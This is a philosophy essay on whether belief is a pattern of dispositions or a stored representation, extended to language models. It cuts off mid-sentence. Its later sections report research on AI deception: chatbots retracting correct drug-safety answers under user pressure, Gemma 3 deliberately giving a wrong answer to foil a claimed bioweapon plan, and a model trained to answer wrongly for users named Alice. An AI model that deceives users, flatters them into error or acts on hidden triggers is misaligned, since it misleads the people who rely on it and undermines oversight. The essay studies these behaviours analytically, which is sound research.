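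Moore and Botterill develop this reply by dividing Schwitzgebel's examples into groups that they think he wrongly treats as one. In their view, the forgotten name is a problem of access. Antonio has conflicting beliefs about God. Strong feeling brings out one in church, and the other prevails in debate. Ben and Juliet each have a conscious belief in tension with a habit or with information that only some unconscious process can use. Blindsight provides a real example of such information. After damage to the visual cortex, people with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can identify shapes there and walk around obstacles.

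The division is useful because these people need different kinds of help. A prompt may restore a forgotten name but will do little for Juliet. Moore and Botterill divide the cases by cause. Schwitzgebel also separates forgetting from self-deception and other patterns, but he does so by what an observer can expect. His account still allows people to look for causes, so Moore and Botterill have shown an advantage in explaining mixed cases, but not yet in saying what the people in them believe.

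The two pairs of critics disagree on that question. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think Juliet fully holds two contradictory beliefs. Moore and Botterill distinguish having a representation from what someone really believes as a person, which can be vague. A representation might affect Juliet only once in her lifetime, or affect only one mental process, and they see no need for a rule about how much influence is enough. Their view avoids implausible verdicts but concedes much of Schwitzgebel's position. If Juliet's representations are definite but what she believes is still vague, her beliefs must depend partly on something besides the presence of representations, and the natural candidate is the representations' influence on how she acts, thinks and feels.

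### Whether most beliefs have a stereotype

Moore and Botterill also argue that most beliefs have no stereotypical dispositions. What a person does depends on a belief together with her other beliefs, desires and fears. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates drank it, knowing what it was. Chisholm used a similar point against attempts to translate belief into behaviour.

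They suspect that the beer example seems convincing only because many people like beer and offer it to guests. Someone who abhors alcohol and learns that there is beer in the fridge might throw it out or leave the house. Other beliefs lead to action but in no typical direction. A woman who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed to catch a train or pull up the duvet, and she would respond differently again at an airport or on a battlefield. Some beliefs, such as that Napoleon died on St Helena, hardly connect with everyday desires. For these, they say, the only plausible disposition is to affirm the claim if one wants to be informative, which would be a "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism.

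The charge of thinness overlooks much of what Schwitzgebel puts in a stereotype. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will also conclude that he died on an island, be puzzled by a plaque marking his deathbed in Paris, and notice if a film gets the place wrong. The woman in bed will expect her clock to show roughly 6.30 and will infer that the shops are shut. Her dispositions can also be conditional on her desires. For example, she will hurry if she wants to catch the seven o'clock train. This makes the list of dispositions endless, which Schwitzgebel already accepts.

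It is harder to explain how anyone knows what belongs on the list. Nobody learns separate patterns for 6.30 and 6.35. People seem to start from what the belief is about, add what they know the person wants, and work out what she will do. Moore and Botterill therefore think that Schwitzgebel has the order of explanation backwards, like someone who defines the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes on each form of transport, and treats limping as an exception. For them, a belief is information, which a person can use in countless ways. They accordingly deny that the man who thinks he is God's gift to women is an example of belief, and say that he has an attitude in the everyday sense of the word.

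Schwitzgebel can reply that this describes how attributors arrive at a stereotype, and that a person still counts as a believer by fitting it. That is consistent, but it gives the content of the belief a large role that his account doesn't explain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum similarly complain that he never says why any belief has the stereotype it has. Curry at least attempts an explanation, which is that attributors' models group the dispositions together.

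### Andi and the BetaHydrians

To test whether belief is a set of dispositions or a state behind them, Schwitzgebel imagines cases in which a person has one without the other. In one, a twenty-second-century brain scanner shows that Andi has a sentence in her belief box that translates as "giraffes are born six feet tall", but she would guess that newborn giraffes are at most three feet tall. If she saw a picture of a giraffe the height of a man, she would assume that it wasn't a newborn, and if a zookeeper told her that giraffes really are born six feet tall, she would be surprised. Nobody is threatening her, and she has no strange ideas about what "three" means. Schwitzgebel expects people to say that she doesn't believe giraffes are born six feet tall, whatever the scanner shows. He calls such a case "mad belief", after Lewis's discussion of a madman whose pain has none of the usual effects.

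In the opposite case, aliens from Beta Hydri have the pattern, and nobody knows what lies behind it. They readily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They picture themselves going home laden with molybdenum, and they feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when a trade succeeds. People would naturally say that the BetaHydrians value molybdenum over gold. Schwitzgebel thinks this would still be right if they lacked whatever inner structure a deep account requires, and even if they somehow turned out to be made entirely of balsa wood. The example is about valuing, but he means it to apply to belief and other attitudes too.

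Most representationalists can avoid concluding that Andi has the belief, because they require a representation to play the right role, and hers plays none. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply. He proposes finding the largest gap between underlying structure and surface that a given theory allows, then asking which of the two it would be better to follow when attributing belief.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory may allow a sizeable gap. They describe a reader who sees a false claim about Barack Obama in a newspaper she distrusts and rejects it at once. Over time she forgets where she read it and becomes more inclined to accept it, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. They think she already believed the claim when she seemed to reject it, and that this belief then grew stronger. Mandelbaum has also argued that people automatically believe what they read. If so, when she first reads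 the claim she is in a position rather like Andi's. Schwitzgebel could say that she doesn't yet believe it but is liable to. His description is closer to what most people would say, but theirs includes something that explains why she later changes her mind.

Appeals to what people would say are unlikely to move Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who readily admit that any respectable representationalism "makes a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what. But Schwitzgebel also argues from what we want the word "belief" for. As in Daniel's case, he thinks our classifications should follow what matters to us, and that for attitudes this is the surface pattern. In a comment on his blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he applies this argument to his critics. He is glad that they study mental architecture, but he wishes they wouldn't call what they study "belief", because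 philosophers then talk past each other.

### Too many beliefs to store

Schwitzgebel also argues that representationalists have the architecture wrong. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from his chapter "Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!", sets out the "industrial-strength" version that he opposes, in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum. It combines four claims:

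- *Presence*: someone who believes something normally has a representation with exactly that content.
- *Discreteness*: apart from brief or rare exceptions, the representation is either there or not.
- *Kinematics*: rational action and inference result from beliefs and desires interacting because of their contents.
- *Specificity*: particular representations, and not their near neighbours, produce a given action or inference.

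The first claim leads to what he calls the Problem of Tacit Belief. Cynthia believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Even excluding the large numbers, she seems to believe that there are cheap beers in the kitchen, at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge door, and so on. If such beliefs vary in nine respects, such as brand, number and location, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them. Storing even 1 per cent would take ten million representations for one small fact about her kitchen.

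The usual solution is that she stores a few core beliefs and the rest are tacit, meaning that she could quickly derive them. Schwitzgebel objects that this counts too much as belief. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but most people don't believe it until they have done the sum. He adds that nobody has evidence of a sharp line between core and tacit beliefs.

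Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already proposed a way to tell stored beliefs from inferred ones. Other things being equal, inferring something takes longer than retrieving it, so a person who has stored only "there are eight planets" should confirm that faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". They warn that speed alone is not decisive, since retrieving an old password can take longer than making an easy inference. Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could separate such differences in speed from the time it takes to understand the sentences, though better experiments might settle the disagreement.

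Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also equate being stored with being literally believed. They can therefore keep Presence and deny, without contradiction, that Cynthia literally believes most of the billion claims, but this makes a great many ordinary attributions false. For Schwitzgebel, the stereotypes for neighbouring beliefs overlap, so if she matches one, she nearly matches the others. The attributions become gradually less apt the further they are from anything she would say.

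Schwitzgebel's Problem of Causal Specification concerns which representation causes an action. When Cynthia gets up for a drink, is it because she believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door, or that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen? Under Specificity, one of these answers, or some definite combination, must be right and the others wrong. To Schwitzgebel, they all seem to be fair descriptions of the same woman. This is a good argument against the view that the mind stores ordinary English-sized claims one by one. It is weaker against Moore and Botterill, who think that people also store information as images, maps, smells and sounds, since a single mental picture of the fridge might explain Cynthia's trip and several sentences could describe it. But Schwitzgebel also worries about maps, because a map that shows eight planets also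 represents countless mathematical consequences that nobody believes until she works them out.

Finally, the Problem of Indiscrete Belief is about gradual change. Ludwig gives two of its examples in *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, a set of lecture slides on the chapter. One is a range of people from committed white supremacists to committed egalitarians, with no point at which the racist belief disappears. The other is a student who learns that the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi in a certain passage, then forgets it over several decades. A representationalist can say that the representation remains while access to it declines. Schwitzgebel replies that if people ever lose a representation, there must be a moment when they lose it. He adds that it is strange to attribute the belief to someone who sincerely says she has no idea, just because a trace survives. Moore and Botterill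 could agree with the second point, since they don't equate having a trace with believing.

### Patterns, causes and excuses

A disposition concerns what a person would do, as well as what she has done. Critics of dispositionalism overlook this when they say, as they often do, that "she believes the bridge is unsafe" only summarises what Ana does. Suppose Ana takes the road because she distrusts the bridge, not because its steps are awkward with a pushchair. Then she would still take the road if the council built a ramp, which we couldn't learn from a summary of her past walks.

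Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept this for personality traits. Knowing that a woman is conscientious helps us understand why she has no credit card debt, and lets us predict that she won't usually leave dirty dishes in the sink. But they deny that her conscientiousness is part of a mechanism that produces her behaviour. So a pattern can explain an action by showing what else would have happened, without explaining how the person's mind produced it. Ana's neighbours usually need only the first kind of explanation, while a psychologist who wants to change her reaction needs the second.

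Positing stored representations doesn't automatically explain behaviour. If the only evidence that Ana has "safe" in one fragment and "dangerous" in another is that she praises the bridge and avoids it, attributing those fragments to her merely redescribes her behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make this complaint about philosophers who speak of fragmented belief but reject storage. To avoid it themselves, they need independent evidence about what she has stored and when she can use it, which is why their proposals about recall and reaction times matter.

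Excused deviations seem to favour the representationalist more directly. Moore and Botterill ask what the belief could be when the person doesn't do what the stereotype leads people to expect. Interference, they argue, requires something to interfere with. Stingy Joe is an easy case, because he keeps the rest of the pattern. He still expects to find the beer and plans to drink it alone. When he faints, he shows none of the pattern. Yet he will know about the beer when he comes round, so something in him must have lasted through the faint.

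A dispositionalist can agree. The packed glass stays fragile because its structure hasn't changed, and Joe keeps his dispositions because his brain hasn't changed in the relevant way. But what lasted might have been one small part of a large network that also supports what he knows about kitchens, shops and his guests, rather than a separate item meaning "there is beer in the fridge". Excuses therefore give good reason to think that real believers have some lasting basis for their dispositions, but they don't show what form it takes.

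### Partial reconciliations

Both sides can accept that something lasting underlies Joe's dispositions, so they may seem close to a compromise. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel says that his account is compatible with the idea that a stored representation explains why someone acts and reacts like a believer, although he bets against it. If that idea were right, the two sides would still disagree about whether the pattern of dispositions makes someone a believer, as Schwitzgebel thinks, or the representation does, as his opponents think. In ordinary human cases, where the two occur together, this disagreement may matter little.

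He doubts that the compromise can go much further, because it depends on what "stored" means. If anyone with the right dispositions automatically counts as having stored the claim, representationalists are dispositionalists who use misleading language. If representationalists mean something more specific about how the mind works, they run a greater risk of being wrong. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject the compromise from the other side, arguing that a philosopher can't rely on representations for the whole explanation and still deny that they are part of what belief is.

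A commenter on the post who signs as Devin, presumably Devin Curry, suggests that the two sides describe different things. In his view, attitudes of belief are the patterns that people track in everyday life, while cognitive states of belief, if there are any, are working parts of the mind. Whether representationalists are right about the cognitive states makes little difference to the attitudes. He would keep the distinction even if they were entirely right, because attitudes and cognitive states play different roles.

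The suggestion works well for Geraldine. A psychologist could find that she has stored both claims about Adam, and her husband could say that she sort of believes he smokes, without contradicting each other. Schwitzgebel more or less agrees, but he wants to reserve the word "belief" for the pattern. He concedes that if Mandelbaum's picture of the mind were perfectly accurate, scientists would have a stronger reason to use the word for the stored states, and his own case would be weaker, though perhaps not defeated.

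## Applying the stereotype to language models

Ana's neighbours can leave open whether her belief is a pattern of dispositions or something stored behind it, but that question is harder to avoid with language models. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, the system adds a probable token to the text, runs the longer text through the network and repeats.

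### How much of the pattern a model could fit

The verbal part of the stereotype is the easiest for a language model to match. If Joe pastes in a list of what he has just put in his fridge, including beer, a chatbot will readily answer that there is beer in his fridge. It can also match much of the inferential part, for example by telling him that he doesn't need to stop at the shop before his guests arrive.

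A text-only model can't perform bodily actions such as fetching the beer. Schwitzgebel points out that if belief required dispositions to bodily action in the world we share, robots might believe things but a purely text-based model never could. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, see less of an obstacle, because people do a great deal in text and we can imagine someone who acted only in text without doubting that she had beliefs. Developers have also connected models to robotic arms (Google's PaLM-E could pick up a bag of crisps from a counter on request) and to code editors, where agents plan a task, change files, run tests and try again when something fails. An attributor can therefore disregard the bodily part of the stereotype for a plain chatbot, much as she disregards the part about speech for a dog.

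The experiential part of the stereotype is harder to disregard. Joe would feel surprised at an empty shelf. A chatbot can output "I'm surprised", but that output fits only the verbal part of the stereotype. Schwitzgebel says that most scientists and most of the public think AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious. He expects this consensus to break and doubts another will form for a long time, because every test of consciousness relies on assumptions that some theorists reasonably reject. On his account, a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between believer, however well it talked and reasoned.

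Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, are more sympathetic to a narrower dispositionalism that leaves out experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species made contact with us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. They add that, as far as they know, Schwitzgebel has never argued that including experience explains more than the narrower view does. He does give a practical reason for including it, which is that we want to know what our friends inwardly think and feel as well as what they will do. If someone called plaid dungarees hideous but felt delighted inside whenever she saw a pair, we would hesitate to say that she believed they were hideous.

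The alien example shows that we might attribute beliefs before settling whether the believers are conscious, but not that we would do so as readily after learning that they felt nothing. Schwitzgebel thinks people's intuitions about the second case probably diverge.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel introduces the term *belief\** so that people can discuss such systems without first deciding whether they are conscious. A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that we can describe in terms of behavioural ones. He suggests that a language model might believe* that P if:

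- it would consistently output P, or text with similar content, when someone asks directly about P;
- it would frequently output P, or text consistent with P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing, for example when P supports an inference to Q and someone has asked about Q;
- it would rarely output the negation of P, or text that would naturally read as a claim of ignorance about P if a human had written it, and likewise for negations of whatever follows straightforwardly from P given its other beliefs*;
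- when P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply Q, and the truth of Q matters to the truth of what it is about to output, it would commonly output Q or enter a state that makes it easier to output Q later;
- these dispositions are relatively stable unless someone presents new evidence against P.

Schwitzgebel welcomes the vagueness of "frequently", "rarely" and "commonly", as he does for human beliefs. He allows that people could refine or extend the list.

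In 2025 he judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes had no preference unless he pressed it. That March he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded in the same reply that the answer was cobalt. But he found models' answers very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and he expected rapid change. Newer models may well get the periodic table right. It would still be difficult to say where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins. He proposes to treat this as he treats borderline cases in people, by requiring only that the attribution be good enough, in the relevant respects, for the purpose at hand.

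Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk, and gives the example of a robot that assists nurses. It is useful to say that one robot knows where a patient's pills are and another doesn't, because the first will go straight to the drawer and the second will have to search. If someone secretly moves the pills, we would naturally say that the first robot *thinks* they are still in the drawer. That explains why it goes there and then asks whether somebody has moved them, instead of offering the patient an empty hand. The asterisk is also hard to pronounce, and ordinary words are already available. He thinks people will stretch "believes" to cover these robots until the new use seems literal, and that doubts about whether the robots *really* believe will come to seem like a philosopher's quibble.

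This is a prediction about how the word will change. He says that in our present language, such a robot would be a perfect example of a believer* but at best an in-between believer. The prediction is plausible, but the change could mislead people. Someone who hears that a companion robot "believes" her birthday is on March 17 may infer that it would be sorry to miss it, as a friend would be. The new sense of the word wouldn't support that inference, and people would need another way to talk about experience.

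### Representations as well as dispositions

Belief* does not depend on how a model works inside. Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, hold that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief appeals to some combination of the two.

Millière and Buckner think the evidence for representations is strong. In one of their main examples, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the state of the board from the model's internal activity. It classified squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Millière and Buckner add that when researchers altered this activity to "flip" a square, the model's next move changed to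 one that was legal on the altered board, so the model was using the information. But Othello is a small, closed world, and Millière and Buckner consider it more controversial whether ordinary language models represent the structure of the real world in this way.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to propose higher offers after it had played the player who accepts or refuses. Coding agents carry out much longer plans, but their goals come from the user's instructions, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and slight changes in wording can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that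 models have beliefs, and they leave the question open.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for treating the task a system was trained on as a complete description of what the system does. Sceptics often call it a category error to attribute beliefs to a language model at all, and they commit this fallacy if their reason is that a model only predicts the next token. A dispositionalist can also set this argument aside because, for her, it doesn't matter what produces the pattern of dispositions.

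Sceptics have a better argument when they question whether the pattern is there. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this the robustness strategy, which is to argue that models' humanlike behaviour isn't robust. According to Millière and Buckner, superficial changes to a task's phrasing can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that the model succeeded because the task was familiar. Schwitzgebel can't dismiss this, since he requires a believer's dispositions to hold across a wide variety of situations. But sceptics have to make the case one subject at a time, because a model that is unreliable about the periodic table may be reliable about Paris. People are inconsistent too, and some apparent inconsistencies can be excused.

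### Explaining a denial

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, a blood thinner. The chatbot correctly answers that it does, but under another prompt it answers that it doesn't. The denial counts against the belief* unless something excuses it. As with Joe, an attributor needs to know whether the failure is confined to narrow circumstances or makes other failures likely.

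The second user may have instructed the chatbot to play a careless pharmacist in an exercise for students. If the denial is only part of that role, the chatbot will give the right answer once the user ends the exercise, and will call the pharmacist's advice a mistake if the user asks for feedback on the scene.

A misread question is like a question in a language Joe doesn't know. If the user asks, "It isn't true that ibuprofen doesn't raise the risk, is it?", a bare "No" could mean that ibuprofen raises the risk or that it doesn't. If the chatbot misread the question, a plainer version should bring back its original answer. If it still says there is no added risk, the wording wasn't the problem.

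Developers also train chatbots to refuse some requests, and a chatbot might output that it has no information about drug interactions. This would read as a claim of ignorance, which should be rare under Schwitzgebel's third condition. If the refusal is only a trained response to a sensitive topic, the information should appear in tasks that don't trigger the refusal. For example, the chatbot would correct a draft leaflet that recommended ibuprofen to patients on warfarin.

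Suppose instead that the prompt includes a report of a large trial that found no extra bleeding. Schwitzgebel's last condition allows for new evidence, so the denial doesn't show that the chatbot lacked the belief* before it processed the report. A reasonable change of mind should extend at least to whatever depends on the report. The chatbot should also stop warning the user about ibuprofen, and return to its first answer if the user reveals that the trial was fabricated.

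The case is less clear if the user simply insists that ibuprofen is safe, and the chatbot apologises and agrees. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's varying outputs may come from a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. In that case, the chatbot might still believe* what it first said, like a guest who praises a bad meal. But Schwitzgebel denies that models have beliefs*, partly because people can so easily coax them into retracting a statement.

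One test is to ask the chatbot, later in the same conversation, to write advice for a different patient who takes warfarin. If the advice warns against ibuprofen, the chatbot has yielded only in what it tells this user. If it recommends ibuprofen, the deviation from the stereotype extends to advice for other patients. Even a warning would only partly excuse the deviation, because users often push back, and a patient who does so particularly needs the right answer. If the user claims to be a pharmacist, it is also hard to tell whether the chatbot yielded to pressure or responded to new evidence, since a pharmacist's word is some evidence about drugs.

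### Why the tests are harder to interpret than with people

A new prompt may change what a model seems to believe, whereas asking Joe about his beer again after the gunman has gone won't normally change what he thinks is in his fridge. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) encountered this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* when they looked for clear examples of deceptive and honest models, which researchers need to test methods of detecting deception. They argue that such examples are still lacking, mainly because a model's beliefs and goals are so difficult to establish.

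A model may treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role, even if nobody has asked it to pretend. One prompt from MASK, a collection of honesty tests, casts the model as a secret service agent concealing a possible breach at a facility under the White House. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but its reply also described the agent snapping to attention and the adrenaline in his veins. MASK would score the reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was dishonest, since it reads like fiction.

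Smith and colleagues looked for further evidence by asking models whether various prompts were likely to come up in real use. Larger, newer models mostly found the MASK prompts unconvincing, and when asked who would write one, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that the question itself may draw attention to how artificial a prompt is. They also told Gemini that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. After a MASK prompt, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini.

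When the opening instructions told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, it was very hard to get it to give up the claim, although strong evidence sometimes worked. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instructions had probably changed what Gemini believed about its own identity, so it wasn't lying. They rejected the explanation that it was just following instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive. An instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end, whereas "You are Qwen" doesn't, so a model that was just following instructions might also treat the two differently.

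If a chatbot playing a careless pharmacist gives the right answer when asked again right after the user ends the exercise, role-play is a good explanation for its earlier wrong answer and supports excusing it. If it doesn't, the chatbot may have changed its belief*, or it may still be following its instructions.

Smith and colleagues also point out that we usually infer what someone believes from what she does and what she wants. We can make good guesses about what animals want, since most of them want to eat, escape, fight or mate. Nobody is sure what goals, if any, to attribute to a language model. Anyone who says that a chatbot agreed with a user because it wanted to please him needs separate evidence of that goal, just as they would need separate evidence that Joe is stingy.

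A chatbot's conduct is less useful than a person's for judging what it believes, because it consists of more text. Joe's trip to the fridge can show that his denial was insincere. If a chatbot outputs two contradictory sentences, it isn't obvious that either one shows the other to be insincere. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that write code or use other tools, since these have more opportunities to act contrary to what they say.

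A model's later output can sometimes settle how to interpret an earlier one. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, claims that the right answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3, another Google model, frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. From the letter alone, someone might conclude that Gemma was deceiving the user or didn't know the answer. The explanation makes both less likely and suggests an awkward compromise between refusing and obeying.

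### What has the dispositions

We know that the Joe who denied having beer is the same person who bought it. The chatbot that warned about ibuprofen is less obviously the same believer as the one that called it safe. The same trained network may have produced both replies, but in different conversations and on different computers.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. He describes it as having quasi-beliefs, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, whether or not it really believes anything. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his reasons for rejecting the idea that we talk to the trained model. A model is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. The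 hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may run on servers in several states while each server handles many conversations at once.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the "virtual instance", one model running on one conversation. If the service switches to another model halfway through, they think a new instance begins, whereas for Chalmers the thread continues. Jonathan Birch holds that a persisting conversational partner is an illusion because little more than the transcript connects one step of processing with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores information about each token it processes and draws on it later. In one mid-sized model, Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 connections to this stored information (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens). Birch could answer that the transcript and the model together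 determine all of this information, so it adds no independent link.

Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, such as the helpful assistant or the careless pharmacist. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to different characters. The believer could be a persona within a single conversation, or one persona across all the conversations in which the same model adopts it. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), both versions require personas to be distinct and stable enough, and Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence that they are as preliminary. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and treats the character as something a user sustains together with one or more models.

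The choice affects whether the chatbot has contradicted itself about ibuprofen at all:

| Candidate believer | Warning in one conversation, denial in another | Warning, then denial in a role, in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | One believer that deviates | One believer that deviates |
| One conversation | Two believers that disagree | One believer that deviates |
| A persona within one conversation | Two believers that disagree | Two believers, assistant and pharmacist |
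| A persona across conversations | One believer that deviates, if the persona is the same | Two believers, assistant and pharmacist |

Goldstein and Levinstein use the second row to answer the objection from instability. If each session is a separate agent, a chatbot that writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday has not changed its goals. But if an attributor can posit a new believer whenever two outputs conflict, no believer will ever be inconsistent, and knowing what one believed at one prompt won't help us predict the response to the next. For a dispositionalist, the best candidate for the believer is the one whose dispositions are stable enough for an attributor to infer some of them from others, and which candidate that is could differ from one subject to another.

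One practical advantage of treating a conversation as the believer is that researchers can rerun it up to a certain point and continue it in several ways. Unlike with Joe, they can directly observe what the chatbot would have output if the user had ended the exercise or withdrawn the trial.

### Relying on an answer and judging a lie

A nurse deciding whether to rely on the chatbot needs to know how it will answer future questions worded the way she would word them. Whether it gives in when she disagrees matters a great deal, since she may have a mistaken idea about ibuprofen and defend it, while how it plays a careless pharmacist hardly matters to her. She can say that the chatbot "knows" about warfarin if it answers her kind of question correctly and keeps to its answer when she objects.

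Someone who wants to know whether the chatbot *lied* has to look closely at one conversation. Smith and colleagues distinguish a known falsehood, where a model believes one thing and says the opposite, from a mistake, such as a wrong answer about an event after its training ended. To judge the denial, it is crucial to know whether the chatbot was playing a role and whether it relied on the truth elsewhere in the conversation. Correct answers in a thousand other conversations are only indirect evidence, since the prompt may have changed what the chatbot believed* in this one.

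Stating a known falsehood is not always an attempt to deceive. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers had trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. They think this is probably a conditioned response, and compare it to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. We can test whether the dog is trying to mislead its owner by seeing whether it stops when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, researchers could vary what Alice seems to know and see whether the wrong answers change in response. A user named Alice who only wants a correct answer can ask under another name.

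## Testing whether a model's outputs fit one belief

A nurse can check whether a chatbot has a stable belief* about ibuprofen by asking about the drug in several ways and seeing whether the answers fit together. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took a similar approach on a much larger scale, asking nine language models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three subjects. They then tested whether one number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, was enough to predict its answers.

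The test measures how well an attributor can infer some of a model's dispositions from others. If a model's answers are largely unrelated, no single number will predict them.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

In the medical cases, the model receives a patient's profile from a US national health survey, which includes details such as age and body mass index. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. Other cases come from Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out which of them is a werewolf. The model receives the information available to one player, and the unknown is whether a particular other player is a werewolf. The remaining cases describe social science experiments, and the unknown is whether the average result was higher in one condition than in the other.

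Three of the sixteen questions concern how likely something is. For a patient, the model has to state a probability, choose one of five ranges of probability, and choose a phrase on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen call for a decision. One is simply whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other twelve include these three:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent.
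- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

Anyone who cares only about the average outcome should give the same answer to all three. The remaining nine questions replace the 2 with 4, 9 or 19, which lowers the threshold to 20, 10 or 5 per cent.

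### From a degree of belief to a decision

Smolin and Wilder write z for the degree of belief, which runs from 0 to 1. For each decision they assume that

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z)

Here Pr(yes | z) is the probability that the model answers yes when its degree of belief is z. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of 0.6, for example, has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and a logit of about 0.41. The numbers α and β describe how the model responds to one question, and Smolin and Wilder estimate them from the model's answers. The larger β is, the more sharply the answers depend on z. α and β determine the model's threshold, the value of z at which it answers yes half the time.

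To see what β does, suppose the threshold is one third (odds of 0.5) and z is 0.6 (odds of 1.5). Under the equation, the odds of a yes are (1.5/0.5) to the power β, or 3 to the power β. If β is 1, the odds are 3 to 1 and the model answers yes 75 per cent of the time. If β is 3, they are 27 to 1 and it answers yes 96 per cent of the time, almost as if it were following a rule.

Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a yes must become more likely as z rises. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any behaviour, just as a catalogue number can stand for any list of sixteen answers. They treat the model's stated probability as a noisy reading of z that is right on average, which puts z on the same scale as probabilities.

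### How well one number predicts the rest

In the main test, Smolin and Wilder used a model's three answers about likelihood to estimate z for new cases, then used z to predict its thirteen decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood. One of their measures was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible curve, made no detectable difference.

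This test is lenient in letting each question have its own threshold. A model told to screen at 5 per cent that always screened at 30 would still count as consistent. Smolin and Wilder ran a harder test, which used the same α and β for every question and the threshold that each question specified. For example, they might estimate α and β from the threshold and cost questions about patients and Werewolf players, then use them to predict bets on social science experiments. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, accounting for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, but for weaker models they were much worse than in the first test.

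In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the available answers. An attributor can therefore learn most of what such a model believes* about a patient's kidneys by asking it for a probability. With weak models, the probability is a poorer guide, and the answers also form less of a pattern.

The comparison between strong and weak models uses only nine, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which they couldn't extract all sixteen answers in the required format. That left 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so the scores of some weaker models may omit their most disorderly behaviour.

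In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models (Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2) write five separate passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases per subject, then sampled five probabilities after each passage. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between passages. Answers that followed one passage helped predict answers that followed another, but generally not as well as answers that shared a passage. An attributor who treats the trained model as the believer will therefore miss variation that depends on the particular conversation.

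### Refusing a good bet

Suppose a model states that a patient has a 60 per cent chance of kidney disease, and then declines the bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. The expected gain from accepting is

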